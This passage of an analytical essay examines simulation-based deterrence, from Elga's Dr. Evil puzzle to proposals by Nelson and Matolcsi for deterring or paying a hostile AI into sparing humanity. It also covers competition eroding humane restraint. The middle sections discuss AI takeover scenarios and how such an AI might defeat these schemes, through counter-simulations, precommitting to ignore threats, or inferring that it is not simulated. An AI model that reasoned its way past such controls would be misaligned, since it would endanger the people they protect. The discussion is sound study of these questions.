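3. If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads would still be 10%.

Let *x* be the probability that the coin landed heads and Al is the original. By the second and third claims, the probability that it landed tails and he is the original is 9*x*, and so is the probability that it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Tails has a probability of 90%, so 18*x* is 90% and *x* is 5%. Al's confidence that he is the original is therefore *x* + 9*x* = 5% + 45% = 50%.

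The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by supposing that the researchers wake only one of the two, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Al goes to sleep worried, because he has a 90% chance of staying in a coma. Whoever wakes up will remember being Al, so those memories are no evidence that the coin landed heads.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that this confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each number a particular probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a particular probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question is more like the one about a nuclear attack. Dr. Evil can treat the two answers alike without giving each exactly 50%, for instance by letting the probability of each range from 20%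 to 80%.

Weatherson rejects the coma argument with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, is one-sixth confident that he rolled a two. Then she hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if the second horse won, so her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the horses. In the same way, whoever wakes up in Elga's case learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so he no longer has a precise 10% confidence in heads.

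He also points out a problem with Elga's principle when there are infinitely many duplicates. If each duplicate has a serial number, the principle gives every number a probability of zero, even though the person must have one of them.

If Weatherson is right, deterrence becomes less predictable but doesn't necessarily fail. If Dr. Evil's probability of being Dup ranges from 20% to 80%, he might surrender when he focuses on the worst case and attack when he focuses on the best.

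### How many copies it takes

If a target knows that *N* indistinguishable copies of it exist, Elga's principle implies that its credence (degree of belief) in being a copy should be *N*/(*N* + 1). Let *P* be the penalty for a copy that misbehaves, and *G* the original's gain from misconduct. A copy gains nothing, because its conquests aren't real. A self-interested target is therefore deterred if

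[*N*/(*N* + 1)] × *P* > [1/(*N* + 1)] × *G*

which simplifies to *N* × *P* > *G*. Suppose a general values a conquest at 1,000 units and the penalty for each copy is 50 units.

| Copies | Credence in being a copy | Expected penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 500 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 49.5 | 9.9 |

Twenty-one copies are enough to deter him. Adding more hardly changes the expected penalty, but it lowers the chance that he is the one person who would really gain from the attack. A mild penalty can therefore deter him if there are enough copies. With 10,000 copies, a penalty slightly above 0.1 units would be enough.

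The copies reason as the general does, so unless he decides at random, they will all give in or all refuse, and the simulator will have to punish none of them or all of them. But if the general cares only about winning in the real world, his copies will share that aim and accept the punishment.

The target can also make its own copies. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his base, each in the same mental state as him and facing torture if it surrendered. If the general faces 100 hostile copies with a penalty of 50 units each, he needs 81 copies of his own, with the same penalty for giving in, to make attacking worthwhile again. The Force could reply with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". The blog post *Adam Elga on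 deterrence* (2007) guesses that Elga himself would not surrender in Dr. Evil's position.

### Protecting the weak from the strong

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people could use the same idea to deter an AI from destroying humanity. An AI that succeeded would leave nobody to punish it, so Nelson's threat would be carried out in a future where humanity survived. Someone publicly promises that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, they will ask it to recreate the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. They will switch the copy off if it tries to destroy humanity, and let it finish whatever calculation it cares about if it holds back. A real hostile AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

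The blog that carries *Adam Elga on deterrence* also lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have made it assume that it isn't in one. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to be manipulated by rewards or punishments. The blog gives the plan a small but not negligible chance of working.

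Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a reward instead of a threat. A humanity that has spread through space would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In some of them, an AI with goals hostile to human interests would take over. The simulators would give that AI ten real planets if, before it was clever enough to detect the simulation, it bound itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it refused, it could expect at most a server to run on.

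Suppose an AI wants only to turn as many planets as possible into paper clips. Sparing the Earth loses it one planet if it is in the real world and gains it ten if it is in such a simulation. If the AI assigns probability *c* to being in such a simulation, sparing the Earth is the better choice when 10*c* > 1 − *c*, or when *c* is above about 9%.

Matolcsi hopes to raise *c* by running many simulations. Elga's principle doesn't directly support this, because it applies only to individuals in the same world. The AI is comparing a world in which humanity won with one in which it lost, and the number of copies in the first world doesn't show which world is actual. Nate Soares, whose earlier essay Matolcsi was answering, also thinks the number of simulations makes no difference, and that what matters is whether the survivors could pay enough. If humanity's survival depended on 75 even-odds quantum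 events all going the right way, the AI would discount any payment by a factor of about 4 × 10²², and the survivors would struggle to buy back a single star with everything they owned. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, especially if one counts civilizations that resembled ours 200 years ago but then took a different course.

Others in the discussion under Matolcsi's post doubt that the survivors would keep the promise. Wei Dai argues that nothing people do today could bind their descendants, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune that way. Wei Dai answers that future people may have better uses for even so small a share of their resources.

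Lucius Bushnaq objects that the AI could start a brain race too. After conquering the universe, it could run simulations in which its younger self gets nothing for being merciful. If humanity has a 1% chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, the AI would need to run only about 100,000 to make its younger self roughly 90% confident that no human reward was coming. Matolcsi replies that the AI would also have to outbid the humans, some of whom would give far more than one planet to save the Earth.

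### How rewards differ from punishments

Promising copies a reward of 50 units for restraint deters the general exactly as well as threatening them with a penalty of 50 units for attacking. But the simulator has to reward every copy if the promise works, whereas it has to carry out the punishment only if the threat fails. A simulator that is confident of success and indifferent to the copies would therefore choose to threaten punishment. If the threat failed, it would have to torture all the copies or admit that it had been bluffing.

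The important moral question is whether a simulated AI is better or worse off than if it had never existed. A copy that the Force tortures is worse off, while an AI that receives ten planets is probably better off. Nelson's plan to switch off a disobedient copy is harder to classify, because the copy loses its chance to finish its calculation but would never have had that chance without the simulator. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI, even one that refused the offer, to end up satisfied that it was created, so the disobedient ones are allowed to keep a server.

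He also has a strategic reason. Others gain little by threatening a target known never to give in, so refusing threats can be a sensible policy. Refusing gifts has no such advantage. A clever AI might therefore ignore the Force's message but accept Matolcsi's offer.

### Why deterrence can require sentient copies

Someone who simulates a rival only to forecast his behavior can leave out any detail that doesn't improve the forecast. But a copy meant to deter the rival works only if he thinks he might be that copy, which changes some of the earlier conclusions about when detail is worthwhile. For example, if the rival decides by a private coin toss, even a perfect copy is useless for predicting his choice, but it could still deter him because he can't learn from the toss whether he is the copy.

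A copy can also work as a deterrent even if it is too inaccurate for forecasting. Suppose a ministry has no record of a foreign president's childhood and gives his copies invented memories. The copies may then make different decisions than he would, which makes the forecasts less accurate. But the real president can't tell by introspection whether his own memories are invented. Elga's principle covers only indistinguishable experiences, so he couldn't use it to work out how confident to be that he was the original, but he could hardly be certain of it. The shortage of data that makes brain emulations poor predictors might therefore do little to prevent their use as deterrents.

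Suppose the ministry wants to avoid causing suffering and makes 100 copies that behave like the president but feel nothing. If he knows this, he can tell from his own experiences that he isn't one of them, so *N* is zero for the purpose of deterring him. Matolcsi accepts this reasoning. He would prefer the humans and animals in his simulations to be unconscious or played by consenting actors, but he doesn't think the AI can be. If the simulators never created sentient AIs, a sentient AI in the real world would know it was real.

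Non-sentient copies would work against a target that isn't sentient, or one that can't tell whether it is. They could also work against a sentient target that suspects the copies might be sentient. If the president gives this a probability *c*, his credence in being a copy can't rise above *c*, however many copies there are. Even with an enormous number of them, deterring him requires

*c* × *P* > (1 − *c*) × *G*

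If the target would gain 1,000 units from attacking and *c* is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 9,000 units. If *c* is 99%, a penalty of about 10 units is enough. So a simulator can't overcome the target's doubts about sentience by adding copies. It has to threaten a much worse penalty, or build copies that the target will accept as sentient, such as brain emulations instead of chatbots.

In the simulator's decision rule, the extra deterrence from sentience is a gain on top of *A*, the value of the added accuracy. This gain could justify crossing the sentience threshold even when *A* is zero.

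The simulator's moral principles can weaken the deterrent too. Matolcsi suggests that an AI that finds its existence a constant misery might conclude that humane simulators would never have created it, so it must be real and can safely kill everyone. He would rather accept this gap in the plan than create such a being. A state known never to run sentient simulations would have a similar problem, because no sentient rival would fear being one of its copies.

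### Suffering as the threat

In Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilizations copy the minds of the dead into virtual Hells. Defenders of the Hells say that fear of them makes the living behave. The living fear what will happen to a copy of them later, not that they might already be copies, so this kind of threat works only on people who regard the future copy as themselves or care about it.

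A simulator could also threaten to torture simulated strangers. Suppose a ministry demands a province from a neighbouring government and threatens to simulate a million people in agony if it refuses. If that government values the province at 1,000 units and counts each victim as a loss of 0.01 units, refusing would mean a loss of 10,000 units, so it has a reason to give in, whereas a government that doesn't care about simulated people would have no such reason. Concern for simulated beings restrains a simulator, but it also makes those who have it easier to blackmail.

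Saad includes manipulation and threats among the uses of simulations that could lead to catastrophe. In a forecasting model, suffering may be an unwanted by-product that engineers would remove if the forecasts stayed as good. A blackmailer, however, needs others to believe in the suffering, since nobody would give up territory to save characters who clearly felt nothing. The blackmailer must also tell its target about the simulation, which makes sanctions more likely than for a secret forecasting project.

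### When a threat pays

Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the message is true. A real target would suspect a bluff, because announcing 100 copies takes far less computation than making them. In the last formula, *c* would then be the probability that the copies exist and are sentient. A target that doubted the copies existed would be as hard to deter as one that knew they existed but thought they probably felt nothing. A film of the laboratory wouldn't help much, since the simulator could fake it. An inspection might prove that the simulator had the necessary computers, but not that anyone in them could suffer.

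The target must also believe that the simulator will carry out the punishment. Once Dr. Evil has refused, torturing Dup won't save the Earth. The Force might still do it to protect its reputation, or because it had bound itself with the kind of commitment described earlier. Matolcsi's survivors face the same problem with rewards, because they are already safe by the time they have to hand over the planets.

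Suppose a blackmailer would gain 500 units if its target gave in, would spend 20 on making the copies and would spend another 30 on punishing them after a refusal. If *y* is the probability that the target gives in, the threat is profitable when

500*y* > 20 + 30(1 − *y*)

or when *y* is above about 9%. A target that usually refuses threats might therefore still receive them. If torturing the copies also brought sanctions worth 1,000 units, *y* would have to be above about 69%. Sanctions can therefore protect a target that sometimes gives in.

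Before it learns of any threats, an AI could rewrite itself to ignore them. An accurate copy would have made the same change, so a simulator that ran one would discover that the threat was useless. But this protects the AI only if the simulator is willing to drop the threat. If the simulator would punish the copies anyway, perhaps to discourage other AIs from making the same change, the AI could end up worse off.

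Anyone can adopt a policy of ignoring threats, whatever their aims. It would protect Dr. Evil from the Philosophy Defense Force just as well as it would protect a humane government from a blackmailer who threatened to torture simulated people.

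## Whether competition wears restraint away

A government that refuses to simulate sentient beings might lose a war to one that has no such scruples. If this happened often enough, the surviving governments would be those that never had scruples and those that gave theirs up to compete. Conscience, law and the fear of being simulated might then restrain a particular simulator for a while, but not simulators in general.

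The erosion argument holds only if sentient detail produces better forecasts than the best substitute, so that *A*, the value of the added accuracy, is large. Sanctions must also be too weak to cancel that advantage, and the rivalry must be close enough and last long enough for the advantage to matter. If a ministry can forecast just as well from a table of past behaviour, it loses nothing by leaving sentient people out of its simulations, and a rival that uses brain emulations anyway is at a disadvantage.

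### How restraint could disappear

Bostrom set out a general version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves, so natural selection works quickly. Minds that spend some of their resources on play or friendship leave fewer copies than minds that only work. In his bleakest case, the minds hand over one mental function after another to more efficient specialised programs, until society is technologically advanced but contains nobody whose welfare matters.

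Competition would penalise a ministry for giving the people in its strategic simulations a pleasant retirement, but also for simulating experiences that didn't improve the forecast. Bostrom fears that conscious minds could be lost because they are inefficient, but in a simulated siege their absence would prevent suffering. Competition pushes a simulator to create sentient beings only if more accurate simulations tend to contain them.

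Carlsmith's talk on whether good values can survive competition (*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, 2025) leaves open whether any intelligent agent that can model itself would be conscious. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness from detailed models of people, but it could still remove any kindness towards them.

Competition can erode restraint even when no one is defeated. In one of Saad's scenarios, brain emulations arrive in 2090 and do mental work cheaply and faster than humans. Most of them live in simulations, because that is cheaper and safer than giving them robot bodies. People disagree about whether they are conscious. Some jurisdictions ban virtual labour, out of moral concern or to protect human jobs, and lose investment and productivity to places that allow it. Opposition gradually fades, and emulations eventually do most of the work almost everywhere.

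Saad describes his scenarios as wild and doesn't think any of them especially likely. This one is also about labour, where the advantage is easier to see than in forecasting. A country that bans emulated accountants can measure the work it loses, but a ministry that gives up sentient simulations may never find out whether they would have improved its forecasts. The ministry might therefore feel less pressure to abandon its ban, or it might abandon the ban because its generals wrongly believe the simulations would help.

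### The arithmetic of a small handicap

A small handicap matters if it compounds. Suppose two states start out the same size, and restraint lowers one state's growth rate by *c*. After *t* years its size relative to its rival is

exp(−*ct*)

If restraint lowers annual growth by one percentage point, *c* is 0.01, and after a century the restrained state is about 37% as large as its rival. If it lowers growth by a tenth of a point, the figure is 90%, and if by a hundredth of a point, 99%.

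Humane treatment alone would rarely lower a state's growth by a full percentage point. Suppose a state spends 0.1% of its national income on strategic simulations, and treating the simulated people well doubles the bill. If the state would otherwise have invested the extra money at a 10% return, its growth falls by 0.01 percentage points. To lose a full point, it would have to spend an extra 10% of its national income. That could happen in a world like Saad's, where simulated people make up most of the workforce, but it is hard to imagine for a ministry that only wants forecasts.

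Giving up sentient simulations altogether could do a state more harm, because a bad forecast can lose a war. Suppose every decade brings a crisis that could destroy a state. A state that uses sentient models has a 98% chance of surviving each crisis, and a state that doesn't has a 97% chance. Their chances of surviving a century are 82% and 74%, and their chances of surviving a thousand years are 13% and 5%. If there were many states of each kind at the start, in equal numbers, those that used sentient models would outnumber the others by almost three to one after a thousand years, although most states of both kinds would be gone.

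Digital minds could make this happen much faster. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution among them might override the values of today's governments and voters in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. They also consider that wars and revolutions might come as often in digital time as they have in human time. If everything happened a thousand times faster, restraint that would have worn away over a century would be gone in about five weeks.

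### A race in which each side can cut corners

Growth arithmetic treats restraint as fixed, but rivals can loosen theirs in response to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility.

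Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

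and the teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. Precautions therefore shrink as the number of rivals or their hostility grows. They increase with *µ*, because cutting corners helps less when capability largely decides who wins.

The paper also works out what happens when teams know more. With *µ* at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
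|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows its capability is low has a reason to compensate by taking risks. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

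More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, but not always. If *µ* is 5, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The paper is about AI accidents, so applying it to the humane treatment of simulated people is an inference. The main difference is that an AI disaster ruins the winner along with everyone else, whereas a ministry that wins a war by simulating a terrified city harms the simulated people and still benefits from winning.

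A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose two ministries compete with *µ* at 2, neither knows any capabilities, and *s* now stands for humane restraint. On a scale where winning is worth 1, *w* is how much a ministry minds the winner abandoning restraint completely, whichever ministry wins. If a ministry reduces its restraint slightly, it gains half the reduction times *e* because it is more likely to win. It loses half the reduction times *w* because half the time it would have won anyway and now treats its simulated people worse. Restraint therefore survives only if *w* is at least as large as *e*, meaning each ministry minds the cruelty at least as much as losing to its rival. If *w* is smaller, each ministry gains by cutting further whatever the other does, until no restraint is left. In the original model, two teams in the same position took every precaution even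 when they were as hostile as the model allows.

The results on information suggest that inspections to enforce a ban could give both sides more reason to cut corners. Inspectors who check a ministry's models for sentient beings may also learn how good the models are, and the rival could find out. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve.

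### Why humane actors might keep up

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves all the competitors worse off by their own standards, as when two countries build arsenals that neither wants. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help such rivals coordinate. In the second, which is harder to deal with, a rival has an advantage because it doesn't share one's values.

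Strategic simulation could involve either problem. If two governments both hate simulating sentient beings and do it only to keep up with each other, both would welcome an enforceable ban. If one is indifferent to the suffering, a ban offers it less, but the humane government could pay it to stop. Suppose the indifferent government gains 20 units from its sentient models, and the humane one would give up 200 units to end the suffering. Any payment between 20 and 200 leaves both better off. But the humane government would need proof that the simulations had stopped, and its willingness to pay might tempt others to start simulations so that they would be paid to stop.

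Carlsmith's hardest case is a "locust-like" rival that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Other rivals want resources for some further purpose, so they can agree not to waste them in a race, but a locust-like rival values the race itself. A government that simulates sentient beings only to improve its forecasts isn't locust-like, because it would accept an equally accurate model that contained no sentient beings.

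Good values need not be a handicap if humane actors can do whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use what they win. Carlsmith calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose two civilizations race to settle the galaxies, one wanting only to expand and the other wanting eventually to fill its territory with happy people. The humane civilization's probes need little extra except an instruction to create those people later. If the instruction slows them by one part in a trillion, they are a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. The lag can't grow without limit, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

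A ministry could postpone its kindness in the same way, by storing its simulated people when each run ends and giving them their retirement once the rivalry is over. During the rivalry it would pay only for storage. But if a run simulates a siege, the people in it starve during the rivalry, and later kindness can't prevent that. Carlsmith mentions, as one way strategy-stealing can fail, that the most competitive strategy might itself involve suffering. Expansion into space has a similar problem, since the minds that guide the probes might suffer on the way.

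Selection may also favour patience more than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to save, gather resources and defend them, whether they want to fill that future with happy people or with copies of themselves. If patience leads a humane state to invest more and grow one percentage point faster, that offsets a restraint that slows its growth by one point. Patience wouldn't help it against an equally patient rival with no restraint.

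A leader may have enough slack to stay humane. When everyone's capabilities are known in the race model, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of hostility. If hostility is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives 20% safety and a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety. But slack can run out. A state twice as large as its rival loses its lead in 69 years if it grows one percentage point more slowly.

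Restraint also has supporters who can act on its behalf, unlike a gene that slows an animal down. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even if only a narrow range of futures is very good, people might still reach one by aiming for it. It gives the example of aircraft, which very few ways of shaping metal produce, but which are common because engineers set out to build them. Governments that wanted humane simulation could likewise fund research into non-sentient models, which would reduce *A* for everyone, including governments that don't care whether simulations are humane.

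### What happens when the rivalry ends

Restraint stops eroding if competition ends, either by agreement or because one actor wins. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom favours what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, because it could prevent selection from destroying what people value. A singleton could be a world government, a dominant state or a superintelligence.

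An actor with no rivals has fewer reasons to run strategic simulations. It no longer has to predict enemy cabinets, although it might still want to predict rebellions at home or aliens it hasn't met. But it also no longer faces outside sanctions, since nobody is left to boycott it or stop sharing intelligence. In the rule for the simulator's books, *A* shrinks and *S* falls to about zero. The actor's restraint then depends mostly on whether it cares about simulated beings and whether it fears that it is being simulated itself.

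Suppose a state at war would gain 1,000 units from using sentient models, but lose 25 to sanctions and 2 to computation. After it has conquered everyone, it would face no sanctions, but the models would bring in only 5 units and still take 2 to run. A state that didn't care about the beings would use them in both cases. A victor that cared slightly would stop if their suffering mattered more to it than the remaining gain of 3 units. Sotala and Gloor make a similar point about superintelligence, which they see as both a possible cause of suffering risks and a possible way to prevent them. They also describe a world locked into conditions in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of time. A cruel singleton could keep a world in those conditions, because no rival would ever replace it.

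This makes the eventual winner's values very important, provided they last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the common objection that the effects of what we do now will eventually "wash out". The erosion argument is a version of this objection, since it implies that competition will undo any humane rule people adopt today. But a ruler who never dies, or an institution enforced by advanced AI, might preserve a rule, good or bad, for much longer than any human government has lasted.

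Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, but he finds the prospect frightening. A government strong enough to stop every secret simulation could also stop dissent, experiments and new ideas. Someone who supports strong central control with ideal rulers in mind might instead get a tyranny or an incompetent monopoly. An authority that can inspect every computer could itself run any simulation it liked.

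### Evidence from four earlier restraints

Governments and scientists have given up useful or tempting practices on moral grounds, sometimes when rivals had reasons to continue them. There are no historical examples of such restraint with sentient simulations.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty provided for no routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If each employee had even a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the programme,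 the secret would have come out within weeks. It stayed hidden for years, so a closed state can keep a very large project secret.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports the claim that rivalry defeats restraint when neither side can check whether the other is complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who defected, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. But the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969 and didn't restart it, even after it learned what the Soviet Union had done. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, however, so having a substitute is not always enough to stop a government from cheating.

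Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria that infected prisoners with diseases, froze them and cut some of them open alive. Its experiments killed about 3,000 people by common estimates. After the war, American officials gave its leaders immunity from prosecution in return for their data. The officials valued the data partly because moral scruples prevented American laboratories from doing such experiments, and they wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. In the same period, American judges at Nuremberg were convicting German doctors for experiments on prisoners. Many later critics have judged that the data had little scientific value.

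The United States thus condemned such experiments in public while secretly buying the results of some of them. A government that banned sentient simulations could likewise buy forecasts from a country that allowed such simulations. It might not know it was doing so, because a buyer can't tell from a forecast what kind of model produced it. A ban that covered only a country's own computers could move the suffering abroad without reducing it.

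Several countries stopped invasive research on chimpanzees in the 1990s and 2000s, while the United States continued. In 2011 an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most of this research was unnecessary, because scientists could use other animals, cell cultures or human volunteers. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, decided in 2013 to retire most of its chimpanzees and in 2015 to retire the rest. The countries that had stopped early didn't resume the research to keep up with American laboratories, and the United States ended up following them.

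Scientists have also refrained from cloning people, although they cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell in 1996. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. This restraint has not faced a hard test, because cloning is dangerous for the child, would give a state no obvious strategic advantage, and is not the only option for infertile couples. A related restraint did fail in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

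| Case | Stakes, as those involved saw them | Visibility to outsiders | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | High | Low | Nuclear deterrence | The Soviet Union broke the ban, and the United States kept to it |
| Unit 731's data | High | Low | Experiments on animals, but not for all questions | American officials secretly bought the results |
| Chimpanzee research | Low for states | High, at a few known sites | Good for most purposes | The United States eventually stopped too |
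| Human cloning | Low for states | Moderate | Fertility treatment, donors and adoption | No confirmed births |

Restraint held where the stakes were low and failed at least partly where they were high. But the high-stakes cases were also the easiest to hide, so we can't tell from four examples which factor mattered more. A ministry's wargames, like the Soviet laboratories, would be both high-stakes and easy to hide. Nobody yet knows whether they would have good substitutes, as chimpanzee research did. The table also omits violations that nobody discovered, so it may overstate how well restraint held.

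Saad suggests gathering further evidence by simulating populations with different values to see which values spread and last. A first attempt probably wouldn't need sentient agents. He mentions Thomas Schelling's well-known model, in which agents with only a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind still sorted themselves into segregated groups. A simulation with similar agents could show whether a restraint that puts an actor at a disadvantage survives among rivals who can copy, punish or pay one another, but not how large that disadvantage would be in reality.

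### Saad's odds

Saad guesses that there is a 60% chance that large conscious simulations become feasible within a century and, if they do, a 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale. Only about 5 of those 25 percentage points come from a ban that humans universally enforce. About 15 come from humans losing control to artificial agents that choose not to run such simulations. Human restraint therefore looks unlikely on these guesses, with only about a 3% chance that conscious simulations become feasible and humans then universally enforce a ban.

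These are one author's judgments, and they don't estimate how likely competition is to wear restraint away, because they don't separate bans that competition destroys from bans that nobody adopts. He doesn't say why the agents would abstain, so his 15% isn't clear evidence that advanced AI will find ways to predict people with less computation. He also warns against assuming that superintelligent systems will make large research simulations unnecessary before those simulations become available.

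The figures also don't distinguish cruel simulations from kind ones. A world where thousands of simulators gave their simulated people long and pleasant lives would count as running conscious simulations on a large scale, just like a world of endless simulated sieges. A universal ban could therefore fail even if most simulators treated their simulated people well.
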